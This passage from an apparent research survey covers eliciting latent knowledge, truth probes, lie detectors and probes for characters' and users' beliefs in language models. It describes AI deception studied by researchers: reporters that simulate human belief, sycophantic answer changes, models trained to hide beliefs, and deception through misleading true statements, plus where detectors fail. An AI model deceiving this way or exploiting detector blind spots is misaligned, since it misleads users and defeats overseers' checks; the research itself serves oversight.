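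The remedy assumes that the predictor works out the facts before it works out what people will believe about them, but a planned deception can reverse that order. For example, a careful robber might tamper with the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but still uncertain whether he will take it. A reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it finds a proof either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. This reporter would finish before the translator and receive a smaller penalty, even though it would report a stolen diamond as safe.

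The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also describe the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The simulator's answer depends only on the video, whereas the true answer also depends on things the video doesn't show. But a bad reporter can vary its answers without making them more truthful, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

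In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50 percent chance that the problem has a solution that works even in the worst case. The simple plan might still work in practice, because the predictor has already inferred what happened, and translating that inference could well be easier than simulating a person. Thought experiments alone can't settle this, and the most direct evidence comes from attempts to find representations of truth inside real language models.

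### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels create the problem, one response is to avoid them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Take a question such as "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and write one version answered "Yes" and another answered "No".
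2. Run both versions through the language model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This makes it harder for a probe simply to detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe to turn the two sets of activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true.

The probe never receives the right answers. For each question, its training minimises

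$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term favors confident answers, because without it the probe could reach zero loss by giving 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25. If it gives 1 to one answer and 0 to the other, the loss is zero, even if it chose the wrong answer.

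The loss also stays the same if we swap "true" and "false", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test datasets, the method averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across ten datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 percent after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7 percent.

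In the most interesting test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, which can lead a model to continue with more wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The probe's accuracy on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so the activations still contained the correct answers when the output was wrong.

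Applying the method where no human knows the answer requires assuming that a consistent probe will detect truth rather than some other feature, and that it will still do so in cases nobody can check.

### Finding Alice's opinion instead

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that consistency can't single out truth. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a river. It would give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every river question, and do the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to one and the probe is always certain, so its loss is zero.

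The proof shows that such a probe exists, not that a linear probe could read the property from a model's activations or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested several distractions. In one test, they took prompts asking the language model Chinchilla whether a film review was positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, 50 percent. Many probes separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly, although with contrast-consistent search, whether a probe did so depended on its random starting values.

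In a more realistic version, the prompts introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's tone. In another experiment, the prompts described only Alice's general outlook, but almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search still learned her opinion on the examples about companies.

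A method designed to avoid relying on human judgement can therefore still find a representation of it. The prompts made this easy, since tracking the opinion of someone whom everyone copies helps a model predict text. The activations still differed between positive and negative reviews, but less prominently than between Alice's two opinions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. They also cite evidence that a standard method for finding the largest variation in the data works 97 to 98 percent as well as contrast-consistent search, which suggests that the consistency rule contributes very little.

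"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" predicts that future unsupervised methods will still have difficulty telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Adding logical constraints might not help, because a well-informed character's beliefs can be consistent too.

### The problem with "not"

Training probes on labelled statements doesn't remove the problem. Azaria and Mitchell trained theirs on statements marked true or false, but Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that these probes, like those of Burns and colleagues, "fail to generalize in very basic ways".

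Azaria and Mitchell's data included no negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Adding negated sentences to a set of common facts reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

Let $\tau$ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be +1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for one with "not". Suppose one direction in the activations encodes $\tau$ and another encodes the product $\tau s$. The two are always equal on ordinary sentences, so a probe trained only on them can learn either. If it learns the product, it will misclassify every negated sentence. *Truth is Universal* describes the relevant activations as lying in a two-dimensional subspace and suggests that this kind of structure explains the earlier failures. It reports 94 percent accuracy on simple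 statements for a detector that uses both dimensions.

The effect also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without "not" and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is fully reversed. Probes on layers 4 to 10 scored close to 1 on sentences like those in their training data but close to 0 on negated ones. Probes on the middle layers did well on both. Someone who chose a layer only by the probe's score on familiar sentences could easily pick one where it fails on negated ones.

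### When a state counts as a belief

Many properties besides truth can separate a researcher's list of true statements from the list of false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give examples such as being true and easy to verify online, or being believed by most Westerners. They propose four standards for calling an internal state a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

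- **Accuracy.** The state should usually be right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Common facts are suitable, but whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct is not, because testers need to know the answer. The reason for this standard is that beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model performs well.
- **Coherence.** The state should respect logic and survive rephrasing. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
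- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and people. If "true" is at one end of a scale for cities and at the other end for numbers, the state fails this standard.
- **Use.** The model should use the state in deciding what to output.

A probe can test the first three, but the last needs an intervention. Testers can check coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model that is confident in both answers is incoherent. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) extends this approach by placing affirmed or negated premises before a statement and checking whether the probe's output for the statement changes coherently.

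These standards exclude many bad candidates, but they were designed to identify beliefs and don't by themselves show what the beliefs are about. A state that tracked what most educated people think could be accurate on common facts, fairly coherent and the same across subjects, and it would help a model predict what people write. To distinguish it from a state that tracks the facts, testers need statements where they know the truth and most people are wrong.

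### Do truth probes transfer?

Since 2025, much of the research on truth probes has been about whether a probe trained on one kind of statement works on another. This matters because probes are most needed for questions that people can't answer, and those questions have no labels to train a probe on.

The first results from 2025 seemed to conflict. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks learned dissimilar directions and often failed on each other's tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B and found that those trained on simple factual statements generally did better on a broad exam called MMLU than those trained on the exam's own questions.

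In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) reconcile the two by proposing that a model has many truth directions, some of which work across subjects and some only within one. They tested this in Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. But the probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying in which the truth differs from what the user thinks or expects.

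In the sycophancy test, the model first answered science and mathematics questions. It then received the same questions from a user who claimed expertise and gave a preferred answer. Ying and colleagues counted it as a lie when the model changed its answer to agree. Some of these changes may not be lies, since a model might reasonably change its mind after being told a mathematician's opinion, and a good probe should then follow the new belief. The low score is therefore partly due to the difficulty of knowing what the model believed.

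In the other test, the model was told to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected a false statement and a true one counted as a lie. Because the labels are reversed here, a probe that tracked only factual truth should have scored near 0, while one that tracked only the user's expectation should have scored near 1, so a score near 0.55 fits neither.

A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. But the probe's training included examples of every kind in the test, so the result doesn't show that it would work on a new kind of lie.

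They also changed activations along these directions. Changes along the subject-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, but changes along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, neither kind of direction is a convincing belief, because the general one lacks evidence of use and the specific ones aren't uniform across subjects.

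*The Confidence Manifold* gives similar evidence about training on several datasets. Its probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) then measured how well they recognised correct answers in other datasets, such as science questions:

| Model | TruthfulQA | Other datasets, after training on TruthfulQA alone | Other datasets, after joint training |
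|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |

The first column suggests that the activations of the three newer models distinguish true answers from popular false ones, which is the distinction we need. But a probe could also learn how misconceptions tend to be worded, which would explain why it does so badly elsewhere.

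Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only wording can detect such shortcuts. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark reported truth directions that transfer between subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated their transfer tests with a classifier that was given only the words of each statement, not the activations. After training on number comparisons that used both "larger than" and "smaller than", the classifier scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish translations, while the probes on two Llama 2 models scored 0.97, so wording can't explain the probes' success.

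When trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" statements, the classifier scored 0.00, because every pair of numbers that makes one statement true makes the other false. On the same test, the probe on the smaller model scored 0.07, so it was probably following the order of the numbers rather than the truth of the statement. The probe on the larger model scored 0.55.

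How well probes transfer to new datasets also differs between model families. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with always guessing the most common answer. In a small Llama model, probes beat that baseline by 18.9 points on the dataset they were trained on and by 15.2 points on others. In small Gemma and Qwen models, probes moved to a new dataset did worse than the baseline on average. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

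In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that switching between formal and informal language left the truth direction largely intact, but that negation and a change of source material caused failures.

### Facts, characters and hidden beliefs

The results on personas are the most relevant to the choice between targets. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer questions as characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. They then ran eight published probes on the 8,916 answers. A probe should flag the character's false claims if it tracks the facts, but not if it tracks the character's beliefs.

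Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the true and false answers came from the same persona. If true answers come from a normal assistant and false ones from a conspiracy theorist, a probe can succeed just by detecting the persona, which doesn't work when the persona is the same for both.

Testing for lies is also difficult because it requires knowing what the model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, checked these beliefs in the models' written reasoning, and confirmed that they carried over to new tasks. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that many earlier models built to test lie detectors don't meet this requirement, so it is hard to interpret a detector's success or failure on them.

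When Cooney merely instructed models to lie, all four detectors worked better in more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Another AI model that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that show up in written reasoning.

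A perfect detector of falsehoods would also miss some deception. Suppose a user asks about a missing file and the model replies that the backup ran normally last night. The reply may be true and still mislead the user about who deleted the file. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Probes trained to detect falsehood are not built to catch such statements.

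As of late 2026, truth probes often transfer between subjects when the statements are plain and the model is capable. They remain unreliable when the truth conflicts with what a user or character favours, or with a trained habit. These are the cases where a direct translator and a human simulator would give different answers, so we can't use existing probes to determine which we have.

Post-training (the tuning that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant) appears to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. In Ying and colleagues' study, probes trained on ordinary truths detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in two Llama models before post-training. After post-training, the AUROC fell to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The drop is consistent with the philosophical claim that tuning redirects a model's states towards human beliefs,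 but doesn't establish that claim, because the representation of truth could have moved within the model while still tracking what is true.

### Marking assertions apart from facts

Another approach specifies the target before training. In ordinary text, a false claim and a report of a fact can have the same form. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want their proposed system, Scientist AI, to explain the world without having goals of its own and to treat what people say as something to explain. The training data would therefore distinguish "someone said X" from "X".

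This lets a model accept that people made a claim without accepting the claim. Bayes' rule shows how the two are related:

$$\frac{P(X \mid \text{said})}{P(\neg X \mid \text{said})} = \frac{P(X)}{P(\neg X)} \times \frac{P(\text{said} \mid X)}{P(\text{said} \mid \neg X)}.$$

Suppose a model gives a 10 percent chance to the claim that people swallow eight spiders a year in their sleep. If people would repeat the claim just as often whether or not it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the chance stays at 10 percent however many websites repeat it. If careful observers would be nine times more likely to make the claim if it were true than if it were false, a single statement from them raises the chance to 50 percent.

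In the vault example, marking the labels as assertions removes the simulator's advantage. The 20 mistaken labels become correct records of the form "the overseer said that the diamond was safe". A model that tracks both the diamond and the overseer can then predict every label without getting any facts wrong.

However, training on the records then no longer rewards the model for getting the unmarked statements right. Some statements have to appear in the data simply as "X", and someone has to decide which. If an editor chooses them, "X" could come to mean "a careful editor would accept X", and the model would again be simulating a person's judgment rather than tracking what is true. Changing the format also doesn't help if every text in the data depends only on what people believe.

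The data would need entries that depend on the facts without relying on an editor's opinion, such as instrument readings, program outputs, or computer-checked proofs. Reynolds (2026) makes a related point in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* by comparing two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If a calibrated instrument produces it, recalibration or a repeated measurement can reveal a mistake. The process has no such check if a language model produces the sentence because such numbers are common in lab reports. Reynolds allows that a model can inherit the effects of other people's past corrections through its training text. But changes in the facts after training can't affect a text-only model's output.

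Even with good measurements, the proposal depends on how the format generalises. A model would learn what the unmarked "X" means from statements that can be verified, and we would then ask it about statements that can't. Christiano and colleagues' simple plan also relies on generalising from easy cases to hard ones. The separate format makes this more likely to work because human error no longer counts against a truthful model. But a model could still learn that "X" means "the available checks would confirm X", and those checks could confirm a false statement if someone tampered with the instruments.

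### When the model has no such concept

So far we have assumed that "Is the diamond in the vault?" has an answer in the model's own terms. John Wentworth questioned this kind of assumption in a 2020 essay on what he calls the pointers problem. People care about things such as diamonds, forests and other people's happiness, which are variables in their own models of the world that they infer from what they see. To direct an AI system at one of these variables, we need to know which function of the variables in the system's model corresponds to it, if any does.

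For the diamond, the function may be simple, for example if the translator can look up which points in space contain it. But if a predictor represents a room as atoms or fields, the rule for counting the people in it may take longer to specify than a simulation of someone looking in and counting, so a general preference for simple reporters doesn't reliably favour the translator.

Sometimes nothing in an accurate model matches what a person asks for. For example, a homeowner might ask a system to keep bad luck out of her house. An accurate model would represent burglars, burst pipes and her belief in luck, but not luck itself. Her belief is the closest thing the system could track, although it isn't what she asked for.

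Peter de Blanc had studied a similar problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology here is the set of states and objects that a model uses to describe the world. De Blanc considers an agent that has a goal stated in one ontology and then replaces that ontology with a better one. He suggests looking for a mapping between the old states and the new ones under which the same actions have matching effects.

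Suppose an agent thinks that a corridor has two positions, left and right, and that each step takes it from one to the other. Its goal is to be on the right. It then discovers a third position in the middle. The two ends match the old positions well enough, but the middle doesn't. It should count as "right" because a step right from the left end reaches it, but it should also count as "left" because a step left from the right end reaches it. A mapping between the old and new positions could count the middle as half of each, but the original goal gives no basis for treating being there as half as good.

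Christiano and colleagues meet the same difficulty in one of their more ambitious remedies. It searches for the changes to a person's model of the world that would let her predict the videos best, so that she could then label the hard cases herself. But the best model may not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". She could then predict very well what the camera will show, but couldn't use those predictions to answer the question. The researchers call the search for the right correspondence ontology identification, and in 2021 they were unsure whether it made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes learning to map between an AI's model and a human's as the core difficulty.

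They compare the task to aliens giving us the program they wrote to run our universe. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the program we could perhaps find the parts that correspond to people and diamonds in a few years, because the right match would be obvious once we saw it. They want a procedure that doesn't depend on this hope about human understanding.

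Wentworth has pursued a different hope, the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which many kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. If he is right, a capable model will probably contain something close to our concept of "diamond", and that concept will still match ours in unfamiliar situations. The model is less likely to have a concept like "bad luck". A tester who asks about luck should not count either "yes" or "no" as correct, because there is no fact about luck to get right.

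## Checking a model of another agent

Some AI systems need to track what people believe or want, including their mistaken beliefs. A tutor has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood, and a negotiator what the other side wants. Before we can score a model of someone's mind, we need to know whose mind it represents.

### Four kinds of agent

Suppose we ask a language model whether Ana thinks the museum opens on Mondays. Ana could be a character in a story, the user, a real person described in the model's training data, or a stand-in for the average visitor.

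| Who Ana is | What settles the right answer | When a tester has nothing to score against |
|---|---|---|
| A character in a story | What the text says or implies about her beliefs | The text leaves her belief open |
| The user | Her actual belief, which she can report | She can't or won't say |
| A named real person | Her own statements and choices, recorded separately from what the model received | Nobody recorded her view |
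| The average member of a group | A survey of the group | Nobody has specified the group, or which average to use |

A fictional character has only the beliefs the text supports, whereas a real person can have a definite belief that nobody is able to check. If a story says only that someone moved Ana's keys while she was on the phone, there is no fact about whether she noticed, and a tester should count neither "she noticed" nor "she didn't notice" as correct. If the story also shows that Ana never learned where the keys were, the right answer is that she doesn't know.

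A model of a person can also track either the real person or the person as someone describes them. A user might describe her boss and ask how he will react to a request for leave. If her description is unfair, the model may correctly predict how the boss she described would react but be wrong about the real one.

### What a false-belief story requires

Psychologists test whether children understand other minds with stories in which a character has a false belief. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories of this kind from a collection called BigToM. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. We can add a third version with no swap:

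| Story | Milk in the pitcher | Milk Noor thinks is in it |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | Oat | Oat |
| Noor sees the swap | Almond | Almond |
| Noor doesn't see the swap | Almond | Oat |

An internal state that tracks the pitcher should be the same in the two stories with a swap. A state that tracks Noor's belief should be the same in the first and last stories but differ in the middle one. If a state is the same in the first two stories and changes only in the last, it may track whether Noor is right.

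Tracking both the milk and Noor's belief about it helps a model predict ordinary text. Noor will tell the customer that the drink contains oat milk because she believes it does. But what happens to a customer with a nut allergy who drinks it depends on what is actually in the pitcher.

A model could still answer correctly without tracking Noor's belief, by following the rule "if Noor didn't see something, name the first milk, and otherwise name the second". To rule this out, we can let Noor see the swap to almond milk and then have the coworker secretly put the oat milk back. Noor believes that the pitcher contains almond milk, but the rule gives oat.

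Questions about beliefs about beliefs allow more shortcuts. If we ask where Ben thinks Ana thinks the keys are, a model can answer with where Ana thinks they are and still be right whenever Ben is right about her belief. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) therefore separates questions that can be answered this way from those whose answer differs from both the actual state and the answers to the simpler belief questions.

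Famous stories are also poor tests because a model may have memorised them. In the Sally-Anne story, Sally puts a toy on a bed and Anne hides it under the bed while Sally is away. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, found that GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 always correctly predicted where Sally would look. On randomly generated stories of the same length, their accuracy dropped to 75 and 87 percent respectively.

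Getachew and Saparov also paired each belief question with a question about events that had the same answer. For example, one question asked where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is, and its pair asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the room with her. Most models did better on the question about events, so their mistakes about beliefs weren't just due to losing track of the story. However, that question also specifies which event to look for, which the model has to work out for itself in the belief question.

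### Probing for Noor's belief

Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a small language model, a story about a character named Noor, followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each head, one probe estimated whether Noor would accept the statement, and another estimated whether an all-knowing reader would.

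Probes on many attention heads accurately predicted the reader's view of a statement. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80 percent accurate. Zhu and colleagues interpret the reader's view as the model's own belief. But the label for that view is just whether the statement is true in the story, so the probe could equally be detecting a record of the story's facts.

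The result for Noor is more informative than it looks, because her view depends on a combination of two things. She accepts "almond" if she saw the swap and "oat" if she didn't. Suppose a head stored which milk the statement names and, separately, whether Noor saw the swap. A linear probe could then get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75 percent, for the same reason that linear probes had trouble with the colours of Othello discs. So the heads above 80 percent have probably already combined the two facts. (Picking out the best of many heads does make the top scores look somewhat better than they are.)

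To find out whether the model uses these representations, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activations of the best heads in several directions and asked the model what the characters believed. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which the model answered correctly both when the character's belief was true and when it was false.

| Change to Mistral-7B | Character is right | Character is wrong | Both |
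|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random direction | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Away from "this is true" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Towards "the character believes this and it is false" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The last direction doubled the model's accuracy on false beliefs. Random changes had almost no effect, so the heads seem to matter. The same direction also raised accuracy from 0.30 to 0.40 on false-belief questions about what a character would do next.

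But this intervention pushes the model towards treating the character as mistaken, instead of setting Noor's belief to a chosen value. That explains why accuracy fell when the character was right. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the intervention raised accuracy on false beliefs from 0.47 to 0.74, but the share of scenarios with both answers correct only rose from 0.37 to 0.38, so it mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another.

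### Sensitivity to the prompt

A probe for a character's belief may also stop working when the prompt changes. *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto et al., 2024) found that changing the prompt affected models' representations of beliefs, even when the change should have helped.

The representations of other people's beliefs improved with model size and with fine-tuning. The published version of the study, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues' *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, uses control tasks and concludes that these representations are structured and not just a product of spurious correlations. Anyone who builds a probe for beliefs should still train and test it on several phrasings. Otherwise, if its accuracy drops when the wording changes, the model may no longer represent the character's belief correctly, or the probe may just be failing to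 decode it.

Similarly, *Mechanist* (2026) reports that an AI system that runs interpretability experiments by itself found separate attention heads for two kinds of belief state in the Pythia models. Adjusting the heads to suit each question produced a net gain of 15.3 percent in a model with 410 million parameters, but only 3.5 percent in one with 2.8 billion.

### How a model links a character to a belief

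Suppose a story says that Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. We ask what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions like this:

1. The model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind in the story.
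2. It copies the IDs for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee". That word now carries the information "second character, second object, second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt. Attention finds the word with matching IDs and retrieves "second drink".
4. The model uses "second drink" to look up the actual word, "coffee".

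Prakash and colleagues call each of these look-ups a lookback. The best evidence for them comes from an interchange intervention. They wrote a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They ran the model on both stories and copied the activations at the last token from the second story's run into the original story's run.

When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the activations contained the drink itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The hypothesis predicts this error, because at that stage the activations contain only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. A model that passed the word "tea" forward would not have answered "beer".

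The researchers also studied stories in which one character can watch the other. If neither can see the other, Bob cannot know what is in Carla's cup, and the correct answer under the prompt's instructions is "unknown". If Bob can observe Carla, the answer becomes "coffee". Copying the activations of the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer accordingly, but only between layers 10 and 23. After layer 31, the researchers had to copy the question's activations instead. Copying both worked from layer 10 onwards. This suggests that a further lookback carries information from the sentence to the question, though the researchers are less sure exactly what that information is.

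Prakash and colleagues ran these experiments on 80 stories that the model already answered correctly, so the results explain how it succeeds but not how often. The stories are also limited because each character is either right about an object or knows nothing about it. The question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" therefore has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?", and the first part of the mechanism could be tracking only who did what. The sentence about who can see whom provides better evidence that the model represents beliefs, because it changes what Bob knows without changing any drink. They also report that the mechanism carries over to BigToM, where characters sometimes have false beliefs.

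### Components shared with other tasks

A model with a general way of representing minds should use it for more than explicit questions about beliefs. Pragmatic reasoning, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, is a natural test. *Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) uses the example "Can you open the window?" This is a request if the speaker doesn't know that the handle is broken, but if both people know, the speaker probably wants to find out whether the window still opens.

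In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use the same components for reasoning about mental states and for pragmatic reasoning. Across 48 models, accuracy on questions about mental states correlated with accuracy on pragmatic questions (*r* = 0.68) and predicted it better than general language ability did.

They then looked inside 20 models for the units involved in reasoning about minds. To find them, they compared stories that require such reasoning with similar stories that don't. For example, one story was about a man who doesn't know that someone has moved his keys, and another was about a printed bus schedule that is out of date. Both involve outdated information, but only the first requires reasoning about what someone believes. They selected the units whose activations differed most between the two kinds of story,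 at most 1 percent of each model's units, and set those activations to zero.

On average, disabling these units reduced accuracy on both mental-state and pragmatic questions, and by more than disabling the same number of units that hadn't responded to the difference. Performance on tests of basic language ability didn't clearly drop. However, the researchers couldn't show that the effect on pragmatic questions was larger than the effect on basic language, and only three of their eight ways of selecting units gave clear results against the control.

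Disabling the units also hurt entity tracking, the ability to track which object is where, by a similar amount. That fits the mechanism in Prakash and colleagues' study, in which ordering IDs link characters to objects and drinks. The shared components might track who or what goes with what, whether or not a story involves mental states. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for a shared social world model "suggestive", which seems right.

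### The person in the conversation

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues used probes to read user attributes from a chatbot's activations. The method is the same as for Noor, but the right labels are much harder to get, because a user's age, knowledge and wishes are facts about a real person, while a story's author decides what Noor believes.

Suppose a 70-year-old woman asks for help with a video game popular mostly with teenagers, and a probe estimates the user's age as about 15. This is an error if the probe is meant to estimate the woman's age, but it may be a good estimate of the age of people who usually send such messages. The problem gets worse if the probe is trained on conversations written by another AI system told to write like a teenager or a pensioner. The labels then record the age group that system was imitating, so the probe could score perfectly by learning how the system portrays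 each group.

A fair test needs users who report their own attributes, including many who don't write the way others would expect from those attributes. It should also allow for uncertainty. If a model gives each of 100 users an 80 percent chance of being a teenager, and 80 of them are, its estimates are well calibrated even though 20 users are older.

### Tracking a mind or its messages

What a person wants can be harder to label than her age, since she may have reasons to hide it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, avoided this problem by having AI agents negotiate with each other over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. They wrote each agent a private table showing how many points each issue was worth to it, so they knew exactly what each agent was supposed to want.

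The agents reached a deal in 96.2 percent of 160 negotiations. In every negotiation, both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but 76.6 percent of the deals didn't include that outcome. Picking at random from the deals both sides would accept would have done about as well on that issue. People also tend to assume conflict where there is none, so this failure doesn't show that the agents had no model of each other.

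After each negotiation, a language model read the transcript and named the other side's top priority. It was right 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Its stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong.

In the most revealing test, the model read the same transcripts as an outsider with its own points table, and only that table varied. It identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6 percent of the time when the table matched the negotiator's, and 51.6 percent of the time when the table's priorities were reversed. The outsider's table contains no information about the negotiator, so the 15-point difference shows that the model was partly attributing the priorities it had been given to the negotiator. Rewriting the messages in a different tone made a difference of only 5.3 points, and labelling the negotiator as senior or junior made none.

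If the people in a test share the model's preferences, the model can seem to understand them just by treating them as similar to itself. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for people whose preferences are similar to the model's and people whose preferences are opposed to them.

Li, Chen and colleagues also asked the model, in the role of one negotiator, what the other side believed about that negotiator's priorities. The model's answers matched the other side's reported belief 72.5 percent of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2 percent of the time. They conclude that the agents track the conversation better than they track what the participants think.

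This comparison is weaker than it looks. A single model answered all the questions for both sides, so the 72.5 percent may partly measure how consistent its answers about the same transcript are. We also don't know how well a perfect reader would have done, because some of the agents were allowed to misrepresent their priorities, and even honest messages might not have revealed them. The effect of the reader's own preferences doesn't have these problems, because the transcript stayed the same. It is the best evidence in the study that the model's picture of the other side includes something that didn't come from the other side.

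Results from games against programmed opponents are more favourable. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs with a known depth of reasoning. The more sophisticated programs took into account that their opponent was also trying to predict them. GPT-5 adapted its depth of reasoning to each program and did better than the human players.

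Sohail and colleagues also used a game in which the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. When they asked models to predict the employer's next choice before making their own, every model's score rose. But only GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance. DeepSeek's were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. As with the agent that trained in an overly difficult simulation of its game, a better score doesn't prove that the player has a more accurate model.

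These opponents are also simpler to model than people. The designer sets exactly how deeply a program reasons, and every move reflects that depth, whereas a person can say one thing, want another and change her mind halfway through.

### Named individuals

In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed people, built a model of each person, and compared the models' answers with the people's own. They also asked the participants the same questions again later, because people don't always repeat their answers.

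For example, if Ana answers 100 questions twice, she might give the same answer both times to 75 of them. If a simulation of her matches 60 of her original answers, we can score it at 60/75, or 0.8. This is fairer than expecting the simulation to match her original answers more often than she does.

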